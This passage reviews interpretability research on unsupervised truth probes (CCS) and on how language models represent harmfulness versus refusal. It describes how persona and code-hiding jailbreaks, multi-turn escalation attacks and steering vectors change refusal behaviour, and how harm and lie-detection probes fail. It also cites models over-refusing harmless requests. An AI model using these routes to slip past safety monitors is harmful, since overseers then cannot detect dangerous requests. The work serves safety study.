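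CCS starts from contrast pairs, each of which is a yes-or-no question written out twice, once with each answer, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". One text is true and the other false, and the researcher doesn't have to know which. The researcher runs the language model on both texts and records the activation at the last token of each.

The two texts also end in different words, a difference that is irrelevant here. To remove it, Burns and colleagues subtract the average activation of all the "Yes" texts from the activation of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts. After this normalisation, both groups have a mean of zero and no longer form two separate clusters. They hoped that the most prominent difference left within each pair would be truth.

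CCS then trains a probe that gives each text a probability of being true. Write $p_i^+$ for the "Yes" text of question $i$ and $p_i^-$ for the "No" text. Training minimises

$$L=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\big(p_i^+-(1-p_i^-)\big)^2+\min\big(p_i^+,\,p_i^-\big)^2\Big]$$

The consistency term, on the left, is zero when the two probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would also satisfy it, so the loss includes a confidence term, which is lowest when one of the two probabilities is near zero. The probe's answer is "yes" if the average of $p_i^+$ and $1-p_i^-$ exceeds 0.5. Since the loss doesn't determine which group of answers is the true one, Burns and colleagues chose whichever assignment gave the higher accuracy.

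CCS answered 71.2% of questions correctly, averaged over five models and ten datasets. Asking the models directly and correcting for bias towards one answer gave 67.2%, and a probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. When Burns and colleagues put questions with wrong answers before each new question to mislead the model, one model's accuracy when asked directly fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 82%. They based CCS on the logical structure of truth, which they thought few other features in a language model would share.

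### Every yes-or-no feature fits the loss

Farquhar and colleagues proved that every yes-or-no feature of the questions fits this structure equally well. Let $h$ assign 0 or 1 to each question by any rule at all, such as whether the question has an even number of letters. The probe with $p_i^+=h(q_i)$ and $p_i^-=1-h(q_i)$ then reaches a loss of zero, the lowest possible, because for every question

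$$\big(h-(1-(1-h))\big)^2=(h-h)^2=0$$

$$\min(h,\,1-h)^2=0\quad\text{since } h \text{ is either 0 or 1}$$

The probe's answer is the average of $h$ and $1-(1-h)$, which is $h$. The proof is short because the loss only compares the two texts for the same question. It doesn't link the answers to different questions, so someone could choose each question's answer by coin toss and still get a perfect score.

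A second theorem extends the result to probes that are less than perfectly confident. Take any probe, pick any set of questions, and replace both probabilities by one minus their value on those questions. The answers to those questions flip but the loss stays the same, provided that the confidence term treats probabilities near one like probabilities near zero. (The original term favoured values near zero for no good reason, and Farquhar and colleagues used a corrected version in their experiments.)

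These theorems don't determine which probe results from training. A linear probe can use only features it can read from the activations, and training may reach some features more easily than others.

### "Banana" and "Shed"

In their simplest experiment, Farquhar and colleagues built contrast pairs from IMDb film reviews by stating that a review's sentiment was "positive" in one text and "negative" in the other. They then added "Banana" to the end of both texts for a random half of the reviews and "Shed" for the other half. The added word was uncorrelated with sentiment, so it was a nuisance but not a confounder.

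The main model was Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, and the activations came from layer 30 of 80. Farquhar and colleagues ran each method with 50 random seeds. Besides CCS, they used k-means with two clusters and PCA, splitting the data at zero on the first component. They applied both to the difference between the two normalised activations in each pair.

All three methods recovered sentiment with high accuracy when the reviews didn't contain the added words, but scored 50%, which is chance, when they did. K-means and PCA instead separated the "Banana" reviews from the "Shed" reviews with high accuracy. The CCS runs, which differed only in the probe's starting weights, fell into two groups, and a substantial number identified the word with 100% accuracy.

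Clustering failed to select the sentiment of the reviews even though the network represented it. In a plot of the first three principal components, the reviews formed two main groups by word, and within each group they separated less prominently by sentiment. A probe trained with labels could also recover sentiment, although Farquhar and colleagues measured its accuracy on its own training data, which can overstate how good a probe with thousands of weights is. A later replication on a smaller model, Mistral-7B, gives firmer evidence, because a probe trained with labels identified sentiment with 94% accuracy on reviews it hadn't seen.

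This was a harsh test because the activation came from the last token, which was part of the random word. Even so, K-means and PCA found the correct choice on DBpedia, a dataset of short encyclopaedia texts where the task is to choose the right topic from two options. There, the correct choice lay along Chinchilla's first principal component and the random word along the second. The random words also affected the results less with T5-FLAN-XXL, an 11-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, although some CCS runs still found them.

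### Why the word survived the subtraction

Both texts in a pair end in the same random word, so subtracting one activation from the other might be expected to cancel it. Laurito, Maiya and colleagues (2024), in *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*, explain why it doesn't. A network can represent combinations of features, so the difference between "positive" and "negative" may itself depend on the word that follows. In simplified form, the difference between the two activations for review $i$ is

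$$d_i=u+w_i\,v+t_i\,k$$

Here $u$ is the average effect of writing "positive" instead of "negative", $w_i$ is +1 for "Banana" and −1 for "Shed", and $v$ is how the word changes that effect. The true sentiment $t_i$ is +1 or −1, and $k$ is the direction that separates true statements from false ones. Normalisation subtracts the mean, which is $u$ if both features are balanced, and leaves $w_i v+t_i k$. If $v$ and $k$ are perpendicular, the four possible values form a rectangle, as the four prompts about cars did. K-means and PCA then split the reviews by word if $v$ is longer than $k$ and by sentiment if $k$ is longer.

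CCS is biased in much the same way. Schouten and Bloem (2025), in *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, trained probes on Llama 2 7B with only one term of the loss at a time, using five datasets on which CCS worked well. Average accuracy was between 81% and 100%, depending on the dataset, with the confidence term alone, and between 60% and 70% with the consistency term alone. The consistency term, which encodes the logic of negation, was therefore less important. A probe can lower the confidence term by using a direction along which activations lie far from zero, so this term pulls CCS towards the first few principal components. That fits another result from Farquhar and colleagues, who found that CCS and PCA agreed on more answers than two independent methods of the same accuracy would, even though PCA doesn't use consistency.

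Schouten and Bloem replaced the CCS loss with one that measures consistency relative to the variance in each direction. Their version has an exact solution, so the result no longer depends on the random seed, and it was about as accurate as CCS. But the random word's contribution to the two activations in a pair is also equal and opposite after normalisation, so relative consistency can't exclude it either. They found that CCS was unreliable on datasets whose pairs differ in more than one prominent way.

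### Alice's opinion

Farquhar and colleagues next replaced the random words with a person's opinion, which real datasets contain more often. They introduced Alice, an expert on film reviews whose answers everyone copies. Each prompt gave her opinion of the review, chosen at random as positive or negative, and then asked for the model's own. On Chinchilla, k-means, PCA and CCS all predicted Alice's opinion accurately but failed to predict the review's sentiment. The CCS runs no longer fell into two groups. The plot again showed two main clusters, this time split by Alice's opinion, with subclusters by sentiment.

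Chinchilla and T5-11B showed this pattern after a single mention of Alice's view, while T5-FLAN-XXL, which is based on T5-11B, needed several repetitions. The methods may not have found anything as sophisticated as a representation of what Alice believes. Farquhar and colleagues point out that the feature could just record whether the word "positive" or "negative" in Alice's opinion matches the one at the end of the prompt. Either way, someone studying whether a model keeps track of other people's views would count the clusters as a success.

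The last of these experiments left Alice's opinion unstated. Farquhar and colleagues gave the model worked examples from DBpedia in which Alice named the topic of a text correctly unless it was a company, an answer she avoided because she dislikes capitalism. Half of the test texts were about companies. On these, almost half of the CCS runs on Chinchilla gave the answer Alice would give, while doing well on the other topics. K-means and PCA mostly gave the right topic, although the plot showed four distinct clusters, which could have been divided either by the correct choice or by whether the text was about a company.

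The evidence for distraction is weaker here. Each test prompt ended with a statement of what Alice says. After those examples, the true statement about a company text is the one in which Alice names the wrong topic, so a CCS probe that gave Alice's answer could have been tracking truth. Laurito and colleagues also failed to reproduce the effect on Mistral-7B. None of their CCS probes followed Alice, although the accuracy of the model's direct answers on company texts fell from 96% to 39%. They suggest that the smaller model represents Alice's bias less prominently than Chinchilla does.

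### Normalising within clusters

Laurito and colleagues proposed a remedy called cluster normalisation, which extends the original normalisation step to nuisance features that nobody has identified in advance. It has three steps:

1. Average the two activations in each contrast pair, and cluster the averages with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that looks for dense groups and doesn't need the number of clusters beforehand.
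2. Within each cluster, subtract the mean of the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation and divide by their standard deviation, then do the same for the "No" activations.
3. Train CCS or run PCA on the result.

The averages are meant to keep the clustering from removing truth. Each pair contains one true and one false text, so averaging them should cancel truth but keep a random word that appears in both. If the clusters then match the words, $w_i$ is +1 throughout the "Banana" cluster and the mean difference there is $u+v$. Subtracting it leaves only $t_i k$, the part due to truth.

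The table shows average accuracy on Mistral-7B. Laurito and colleagues drew their distracting words at random from a corpus. They tested sensitivity to wording on CommonClaim, a dataset of true and false statements that includes many common misconceptions.

| Test | Method | Ordinary normalisation | Cluster normalisation | Probe with labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random words | CCS | 53% | 77% | 94% |
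| Random words | PCA | 51% | 81% | 94% |
| Alice's stated opinion | CCS | 56% | 77% | 85% |
| Alice's stated opinion | PCA | 68% | 69% | 85% |
| CommonClaim, plain prompt | CCS | 66% | 65% | 81% |
| CommonClaim, careful professor | CCS | 76% | 76% | 81% |

Cluster normalisation worked well against random words on most of the six models tested. With Alice's stated opinion, it helped CCS but hardly changed PCA. Alice's opinion also had less effect on Mistral-7B than it had on Chinchilla. Most ordinary CCS probes scored near chance on sentiment, but only a few predicted Alice's opinion. Cluster normalisation made the results worse on Phi-2, a small Microsoft model.

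In the CommonClaim test, one version of the prompt presented the answers as those of a professor told to avoid common myths. That wording raised the accuracy of CCS by about ten points, and cluster normalisation did not narrow the gap. Every prompt in a run used the same wording, so there were no separate clusters to normalise. Laurito and colleagues conclude that their method doesn't distinguish what a model knows from what it attributes to a character.

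The method also cannot distinguish a nuisance from the property of interest. Suppose the clusters match the sentiment of the reviews, which is possible because both texts in a pair contain the same review. In a cluster of positive reviews, $t_i$ is always +1, so the mean difference includes $k$ and the normalisation removes the feature the researcher wanted. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on the pair averages containing no information about the answer. A researcher who clustered requests and normalised each group in this way could also remove harmfulness, if harmfulness separated the groups.

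An experiment in Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, partly supports this argument. They used ordinary normalisation but varied the share of correct solutions in a training set of maths problems. Making the solutions all correct or all incorrect has the same effect as a cluster with only one kind of answer. CCS and PCA did much worse than on a balanced set when every solution was correct, but they did as well or better when every solution was incorrect. The argument doesn't explain the second result.

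### Newer models

Canavan and colleagues also repeated the opinion test on Llama 3.1 8B. Each prompt contained a maths problem, one correct and one incorrect solution, and a remark that a professor favoured one of them, chosen at random. The remark lowered most methods' accuracy by over 10 percentage points. Extra punctuation in one solution lowered it by less than 5 points for most methods, and a change of tense by less than 2. Cluster normalisation didn't appreciably improve CCS or PCA. The professor named a different number in each problem, so the prompts probably didn't form clusters according to which solution the professor favoured.

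A further test used political statements labeled for factual accuracy and for political leaning, with no correlation between the two labels. Even when the prompt asked whether a statement was accurate, the predictions of nearly every method matched political leaning better than accuracy. The exceptions were ensembles that combined many principal components, and these didn't perform reliably on the other tests. A model of this size may not encode whether many of the statements are accurate, but that alone would produce predictions unrelated to either label. Canavan and colleagues attribute the results to salience, but they infer a feature's salience from whether the methods picked it, so this describes the results more than it independently explains them.

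Rare properties are especially hard to find without labels. A yes-or-no feature present in 1% of examples has about a twenty-fifth of the variance of one present in half of them. Canavan and colleagues tested unsupervised methods on sequences of computer commands, some of which secretly downloaded malware. In the training sets, 99% or 100% of the sequences were safe. No unsupervised method ranked a random safe sequence above a random malicious one more than 75% of the time. A probe trained on an unrelated task, labelled comparisons between numbers, did so 87% of the time on Llama 3.1 70B.

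The prominent feature can also change during a conversation. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained 100 CCS probes on Gemma 3 27B and kept the 70 that classified basic facts with at least 90% accuracy. After a long role-play about the model's consciousness or about spiritual energy, many of these probes did worse than chance on the same kind of facts, although the model still answered 95% of such questions correctly.

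Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, applied CCS to 16 models, using pairs of harmful and safe statements. As a control, they replaced "not" with a meaningless string, and the probe then separated the harmful statements from the safe ones less well in the larger models. This suggests that the probe responded to the statements' meaning. But harmful statements in such pairs also tend to be false, hostile and widely condemned, and the control disrupts all of these differences at once, so it can't show that the probe found harmfulness in particular.

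Labels prevent these errors only if the labelled data separate the property of interest from its confounders. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested eight existing probes for truth or deception on Llama 3.3 70B, Gemma 3 27B and Gemma 4 31B, using three new datasets. In the first, the false answer was the more likely one. In the second, it matched the private belief of a character the model was playing, and in the third, it followed a formatting instruction that the true answer broke. Every probe failed at least one of the three tests. The team then trained a new probe on elementary facts, adding answers that conflicted with an instruction so that truth and obedience no longer went together. This probe passed all three tests, although the same team had designed both the probe and the tests.

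## What do language models group harmful requests by?

Developers train chatbots to refuse harmful requests and answer harmless ones, so harmfulness and refusal nearly always occur together. If the activations for harmful requests form a cluster, that may be because of what the requests ask for or because the model is about to refuse them. An analyst who finds a jailbreak prompt's activations among those of harmless requests can't tell whether the model failed to recognise the harm or recognised it and was going to answer anyway. Zhao, Huang and colleagues tried to distinguish the two explanations in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) by using requests for which harmfulness and refusal don't occur together.

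### Requests that break the pattern

Some harmful requests get past a model's training, and some harmless ones trigger a refusal. Llama 3, for example, refused to answer "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", which is a question about finance. Zhao and colleagues first computed two centroids, or average activations, from requests that the model had handled correctly: $\mu_{RH}$ for refused harmful requests and $\mu_{AH}$ for accepted harmless ones. They then scored the activation $h$ of each mishandled request by

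$$s(h)=\cos(h,\mu_{RH})-\cos(h,\mu_{AH})$$

A positive score means that the request is closer to the refused harmful group. The two explanations predict opposite signs:

| Mishandled request | Grouping by harmfulness | Grouping by refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | $s>0$ | $s<0$ |
| Harmless but refused | $s<0$ | $s>0$ |

The rectangle from the four-prompt example shows what the sign measures, with harmfulness ($\pm a$) and refusal ($\pm b$) in place of goal and framing. The centroids are then $(a,b)$ and $(-a,-b)$, and a harmful request that the model accepts is at $(a,-b)$. Its score is

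$$s=\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}-\left(-\frac{a^2-b^2}{a^2+b^2}\right)=\frac{2\,(a^2-b^2)}{a^2+b^2}$$

The score is positive if harmfulness accounts for more of the variance than refusal and negative if it accounts for less. A positive score therefore doesn't show that refusal is missing from the activation. Real activations also share a part across all prompts, which can push every score up or down, so zero may not be the best dividing line. Zhao and colleagues used zero but acknowledged that the right threshold could differ.

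### The grouping depends on the token

A chat model receives each user message inside a template of fixed markers. The template adds a few tokens after the instruction to end the user's turn and open the model's. When Zhao and colleagues left these tokens out, the share of harmful requests refused fell from 100% to 85.3% in Llama 2 Chat 7B, from 96% to 58.9% in Llama 3 Instruct 8B and from 98% to 81.3% in Qwen2 Instruct 7B. They therefore computed the scores at two positions, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the template. The network can draw on the whole request at both positions.

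At the last instruction token, the average scores followed harmfulness in all three models. Harmful requests that the model accepted were closer to the refused harmful group, and harmless requests that it refused were closer to the accepted harmless group. At the end of the template, both results reversed and the scores followed refusal, although in Llama 2 this happened only in the later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tried the tokens in between and two tokens before the end of the instruction. Only the last instruction token gave the harmfulness pattern for both kinds of request in every model. Moving the measurement by a few tokens can change whether requests are grouped by harmfulness or by refusal.

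These are averages, and many individual requests don't follow them. Zhao and colleagues built a detector, Latent Guard, that labels a request as harmful if its score at the last instruction token, averaged over the layers, is positive. It correctly labelled 93.9% of the harmful requests that Llama 2 had accepted, but only 59.3% for Llama 3 and 54.6% for Qwen2. So in the two newer models, the harmful requests that had been accepted were split fairly evenly between the two groups. The detector did better on harmless requests that the models had refused, correctly labelling 100% for Llama 2, 78.5% for Llama 3 and 91.6% for Qwen2.

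### The datasets behind the centroids

The source of the prompts is a confounder here. The refused harmful requests came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, two collections of plainly harmful prompts. The refused harmless requests all came from XSTest, a set of harmless prompts containing alarming words. Zhao and colleagues put the XSTest prompts that a model had answered into the accepted harmless group, along with everyday instructions from the Alpaca dataset. A refused XSTest prompt may therefore be close to the accepted harmless centroid partly because it shares a source and form with some of the prompts in that group. Form could matter a lot at the last instruction token, which is often a punctuation mark, because the typo experiments showed that changing the final punctuation can move an activation a long way.

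The harmful requests also differed between the two positions. With the full template, the models refused almost everything in AdvBench and JailbreakBench, so Zhao and colleagues needed a third collection, SORRY-Bench, to find enough harmful requests that the models accepted. For the last instruction token, they left out the closing tokens, which made such requests easier to find in the original two collections.

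At the end of the template, the refused XSTest questions were closer to harmful requests from other datasets than to a group that included other XSTest questions. Shared sources can't explain this, so the evidence for grouping by refusal at the end of the template is stronger than the evidence for grouping by harmfulness at the last instruction token.

Matched pairs of requests, one harmful and one harmless, give a cleaner test. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) used such pairs to compute a harm direction at the instruction token. On OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS, the harmful and harmless requests were 5.01 standard deviations apart along this direction, and its cosine with the refusal direction was only 0.16. The network therefore probably represents harmfulness separately from refusal at this position. Harmfulness may still not dominate the distances there,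 because a feature can be easy to read and have little variance.

### Steering the model

Zhao and colleagues also tested whether the two directions affect a model's behavior. They defined the harmfulness direction as the difference between the harmful and harmless centroids at the last instruction token, and the refusal direction as the difference between the refused and accepted centroids at the end of the template. They then steered the models by adding one of these vectors to the activations while the model processed a prompt. Either vector could make a model refuse harmless instructions. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to as much as 94%, and the refusal direction to 100%. The harmfulness direction was much less effective on the other two models.

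The two directions had an average cosine of about 0.1 on Llama 2. That alone would be weak evidence that they represent separate concepts, because Zhao and colleagues computed both from much the same groups of requests. A network could represent a single difference between those groups along one direction at one token and another a few tokens later.

They therefore designed a task in which recognising harm and refusing should lead to different words. After each instruction they added the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" The model had to reply "Certainly" if so and "No" otherwise. For a harmless instruction, the correct answer is "No", which is also how refusals typically begin. Adding the harmfulness direction changed many of these answers to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction mostly left them at "No". For harmful instructions, subtracting the harmfulness direction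 produced "No", while subtracting the refusal direction did not. Qwen2 and Llama 3 both behaved this way, with somewhat different wordings of the question.

This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction contains information that the models use to judge harm, but weaker evidence that the refusal direction does not affect that judgement. Adding the refusal direction only to the instruction had almost no effect, so Zhao and colleagues added it to every token, including those just before the answer. There it may have made "No" more likely regardless of the model's judgement. Steering also does not show what produced the original clusters. The difference between two centroids contains everything that separates the groups, including the style of the datasets, and adding it would still change the answers if only part of it concerned harm.

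### Layers and tasks

The choice of layer also matters. *HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) computed the harmfulness and refusal directions from 300 harmful AdvBench prompts and 300 ordinary chatbot prompts. In Llama 3.1 8B, the cosine between the two directions peaked around layer 12, where they nearly coincided, then fell until they were almost perpendicular in the late layers. At layer 12 of that model, an analyst would be unlikely to distinguish harmfulness from refusal by choosing a different token.

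In the late layers, jailbreak prompts that gave the model a persona still had a high value on the harmfulness direction but a low one on the refusal direction. Prompts that hid the request in computer code had low values on both. Only the persona prompts fit the idea that a jailbreak blocks refusal while leaving recognition of harm intact. An analyst would find the code prompts close to harmless requests at either token.

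Language models may group requests by task as well as by harmfulness or refusal. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026), activations formed five clusters by the task in the prompt, and harmless prompts the model refused lay among prompts it answered. Clustering may therefore separate prompts by task before it separates refused prompts from answered ones.

### Attacks spread over a conversation

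Many attacks lead up to a harmful request over several messages, each of which may look innocent. In *The Geometry of Harmfulness in Multi-Turn Attacks*, Husieva and Alvarez (2026) studied three automated methods for such attacks on Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. One method escalates gradually, another approaches its goal through fictional characters, and a third writes a plan before carrying it out. The goals came from JailbreakBench, which pairs 100 harmful goals with 100 harmless ones on the same topics. Husieva and Alvarez chose it because a direction derived from unmatched groups could partly encode a subject such as chemistry.

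Husieva and Alvarez computed a harmfulness direction at the last token of the attacker's message and an outcome direction (successful minus failed attacks) at the marker that ends the turn. The two directions were only weakly aligned across models and attack methods, which extends the earlier result to conversations. The outcome direction is a rough substitute for refusal, because an attack can also fail when the model gives a useless answer. The evidence is correlational because they didn't steer the models.

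They also found that harmful conversations became easier to distinguish from harmless ones in later turns, and concluded that these attacks don't succeed by hiding harmfulness from the model. The comparison doesn't isolate harmfulness well enough to support that. The harmful conversations were attacks and the harmless ones were ordinary dialogues, so the attacker's tactics built up along with the harm. Directions from different attack methods had low to moderate cosine similarity, as expected if each direction substantially reflected its own method's tactics. The test goals weren't matched by topic either, and the harmless ones included questions about Napoleon's invasion of Russia and the Hollywood Walk of Fame. Using the same escalating tactics to pursue harmless goals on matched topics would show how much of the separation comes from harm.

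### Personas in the system prompt

A system prompt is a set of instructions that an operator places before the conversation, often to give the model a role or personality. *Making Your LLMs More Objective* (Cao, 2026) tested how these roles and personality traits affect how three small models handle harmful requests. In Llama 3.2 3B, adding a role or trait changed the decision to refuse or answer for an average of 12.4% of harmful requests and 11.4% of harmless ones. Benign roles and ordinary personality traits had an effect, as did roles designed to make the model misbehave.

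Cao then drew an axis from the average harmless request to the average harmful one, using requests with no trait in the system prompt, and measured how far adding each trait moved harmful requests along it. Most traits moved them towards the harmless side. The average shifts for different traits had much in common, with four directions capturing 77% to 79% of the variance among them. An analyst who pooled requests from services with different system prompts could therefore find that requests clustered by trait, or that some harmful requests had moved closer to harmless ones without any change in their wording.

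Cao calls this a shift in the model's safety representation, which leaves open whether the model came to represent the requests as less harmful. The measurements come from the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found that refusal dominates, so the shift may mean only that the model had become more likely to answer. Measuring it again at the last token of the user's instruction, with topic-matched requests, would help to separate these two possibilities. The distinction hardly matters for predicting refusals, and the shift is the right thing to measure for that purpose.

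### Kinds of harm

Harmful requests need not form a single group even where harmfulness is the main influence. Zhao and colleagues computed separate harmfulness and refusal directions for categories such as physical harm and illegal activities. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence had an average cosine of 0.6 with those for other categories, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. If each direction is the sum of a shared part and an unrelated part specific to its category, and all have equal length, the cosine equals the fraction of the squared length that comes from the shared part. About 40% of the harmfulness direction's squared length would then be specific to the category, compared with 11% for the refusal direction.

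The part specific to each category of harm affects behaviour. When Zhao and colleagues tried to make Qwen2 judge hateful and violent requests harmless, subtracting the direction for that category worked every time, as did subtracting the one for adult content. The direction for political campaigning worked only 32% of the time, and the average direction over all categories worked 52%. Topic may explain some of the difference, because requests about elections and requests about violence differ in subject as well as in the kind of harm.

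For a related reason, Latent Guard with Qwen2 recognised only 21.5% of the sexual content in an OpenAI moderation dataset. The figure rose to 94.1% after Zhao and colleagues added examples from the dataset to the harmful group. The group may have lacked a kind of harm, or it may have lacked texts in the dataset's style. The reported scores can't distinguish these explanations because they cover only harmful texts. Testing harmless texts from the same dataset would distinguish them, because a detector that had learned about harm should still classify those texts as harmless.

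### Clusters of harmful text

Other safety studies cluster embeddings of harmful text to find out what kinds of harm it contains. For *HarmProfile*, Ma, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected 80,539 harmful outputs from 23 models, in 15 categories with 57 subcategories. They plotted the embeddings with t-SNE, which arranges points on a page so that close neighbours mostly stay close. Most categories formed coherent clusters. Ma and colleagues conclude that the embeddings capture "genuine semantic structure rather than surface-level lexical overlap".

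The plot can't support the second half of that claim. Texts about malware and texts about eating disorders use different words, so a method that only counted words could also separate many of the categories. Each subcategory also had its own workspace, in which a model had to write test cases for a particular classifier, such as a fake news detector. The instructions and the classifier varied with the kind of harm, so texts could cluster because they came from the same assignment.

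Ma and colleagues controlled some nuisance features. Every workspace required the same file format and applied similar checks, and several models worked in each one, so no category depended on a single model's style. To deal with the rest, they could ask models to write about the same harm under two assignments and about two harms under the same assignment. If the texts still grouped by harm, the assignment probably wouldn't be the reason. Comparing the clusters with those from simple word counts would show what the embeddings add. Adding harmless texts on the same subjects, such as a bank's warning about fraud, would show whether the clusters depend on harm or only on topic. This test matters less for a study meant only to list the subjects of harmful outputs, because topic is then the property of interest.

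When a study compares models, the source model becomes the main possible confound. Ma and colleagues used a measure called MAUVE to score how much the embeddings of two models' harmful outputs overlapped. Models from the same family usually overlapped more than models from different families. They infer that harmful content reflects a model's training as well as its capability. But models from one family may also share a writing style, which could increase the overlap. The same comparison on harmless outputs would provide a baseline, and only overlap beyond it would be evidence about harmful content specifically.

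### Clusters of harmful replies

In *Simulating Psychological Risks in Human-AI Interactions*, Archiwaranguprok, Albrecht and colleagues (2025) set out to classify how chatbots make a crisis worse. They generated 2,160 scenarios from 18 real cases involving addiction, anorexia, depression, homicide, psychosis or suicide, and ran conversations with four models. A language model judged that 51,693 of the replies made the user's situation worse. The researchers embedded each of these replies together with the user's message, ran k-means, and ran it again within each cluster. They obtained four categories and 15 smaller clusters, which a language model named after reading 10 to 15 examples from each. They call the result a taxonomy of failure patterns.

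Much of the clustering appears to follow topic. Homicide scenarios make up 87.1% of the cluster called aggression escalation, and anorexia scenarios make up 94.3% of the one called eating disorder enablement. Three of the 15 clusters have the same name, "Minimizing Emotional Distress". One consists largely of conversations about suicide and depression, another is 77.4% psychosis, and the third is just over half addiction. Together they contain 20,477 replies, or 40% of the total. If the names are right, the algorithm divided a single failure pattern by topic. Including the user's message in the embedding probably contributed, since that message describes the crisis regardless of how the model replies.

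Another division seems to come from which model wrote the replies. The two clusters within aggression escalation have similar descriptions, but Google's Gemma 3 wrote 74.0% of the replies in one, and Sao10K Euryale, a model popular for role-play, wrote 59.6% of those in the other. The clusters may differ more in style than in the kind of failure. In another cluster, Llama 4 Maverick wrote 98.4% of the replies, which mostly repeated "I can't help with that". The stock phrase is the failure in that cluster, so removing everything specific to the model would remove a real finding.

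A separate clustering of the 2,160 scenarios may also have picked up an irrelevant feature, the real case each scenario was generated from. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues chose the number of clusters by silhouette score, which compares each item's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the nearest other one. The score runs from −1 to 1, and their best first split scored only 0.273. Each real case had produced 120 scenarios, and four of the 12 final clusters have between 111 and 122 members, so some clusters may consist almost entirely of variations on one case. Counting the cases in each cluster would confirm or rule this out.

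The design did control for age, gender and income. Every case appeared with the same mix of each, so they could not be confounded with the type of crisis. All four models also received the same user messages, but keeping only the harmful replies removed this balance. Readers can see the problem only because Archiwaranguprok and colleagues report the shares of topics and models in their clusters.

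Researchers could test whether the clusters reflect failure patterns by embedding the replies without the user's messages and having people label a sample by type of failure. They could then compare replies that match on either topic or type of failure but not both, as in the study of harmfulness and refusal. For example, a reply that plays down a user's distress about suicide should be closer to one that plays down a delusion than to one that encourages a suicidal user to take a risk. If it is closer to the other reply about suicide, the embedding is still grouping mainly by topic.

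## Does the gap between harmful and harmless prompts show that a model recognises harm?

A language model's activations for harmful prompts usually lie well apart from its activations for harmless ones. Researchers have taken this gap as a sign that the model recognises harm, and have trained probes on it to detect dangerous requests. But the two sets of prompts can also differ in source, format and wording. *False Sense of Security* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025) tested which of these differences the probes respond to.

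### Familiar and unfamiliar datasets

Wang and colleagues trained probes on the final-layer activation at the last token in seven models of 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe was trained on one harmful and one harmless dataset. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same two datasets. They then tested the probes on datasets not used in training. The table gives the range over the seven models for probes trained on Alpaca and one of two harmful datasets, BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions.

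| Test prompts | Correct label | Labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Held out from the training datasets | both | 98.8–100% |
| Dolly, a set of everyday instructions | harmless | 79.2–95.2% |
| HarmBench | harmful | 0–30.5% |
| AdvBench | harmful | 0.4–43.4% |

Each unfamiliar dataset contains only harmful or only harmless prompts, so accuracy on HarmBench and AdvBench, where every prompt is harmful, is the share of prompts that the probe flagged. The probes labelled most unfamiliar prompts, harmful or not, as harmless. They may have been unable to tell the two kinds apart, or they may have ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones fairly well but scored nearly all of them below the threshold.

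The usual way to separate these explanations is the AUC, the probability that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one. It is 0.5 for guessing and doesn't depend on a threshold. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026), four probes trained on XSTest had AUCs between 0.67 and 0.84 on another collection, OR-Bench. But with the threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts, they caught only 19% to 34% of OR-Bench's. The near-zero accuracies in the table are alarming for anyone who wants to use such a probe as a filter, but they understate what it has learned.

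Sentence type may also have contributed. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions and Alpaca largely of instructions, so a probe could do well in training by distinguishing questions from instructions. Such a probe would classify AdvBench's harmful prompts as harmless, because they are also instructions.

### What word counts can do

In the first of their three studies, Wang and colleagues replaced the probe with a naive Bayes classifier, which does not use the network's activations. It counts how often each word or short sequence of words occurs in the harmful and harmless training prompts, then combines those frequencies to label a new prompt. Its accuracy on held-out prompts from the training datasets was 84% to 100%, and mostly above 95%. Probes on the first layer, where the network has done little processing, were 94% to 98% accurate. High accuracy on these datasets is therefore poor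 evidence that a probe detects anything as abstract as harm.

The comparison does not show whether the probes use the same cues as the word counts. *The Illusion of Intent* tested this by removing the most predictive words from prompts, and the probes' AUC fell from 1.0 to below 0.10. This drop shows that the probes relied heavily on those words. The activations still separated harmful from harmless prompts, but in the opposite direction. A probe with no information would score about 0.5, whereas an AUC below 0.10 means that the harmful prompt scored lower than the harmless one in over 90% of pairs.

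### Harmless rewrites

In their second study, Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o replace the harmful content of each prompt with something innocent while keeping the grammar and length. For example, "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The probes flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless rewrites as harmful, across three models, four harmful datasets and two harmless ones. The paper reports these results as accuracies of 8% to 37%, because the correct label for a rewrite is harmless.

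In the third study, GPT-4o rephrased the harmless rewrites of AdvBench and HarmBench without changing their meaning. The probes now passed 83% to 100% of them. Arranged by content and phrasing, the shares of these two datasets that the probes flagged look like this:

| Content | Original phrasing | New phrasing |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | nearly all | not tested |
| Harmless | 64–79% | 0–17% |

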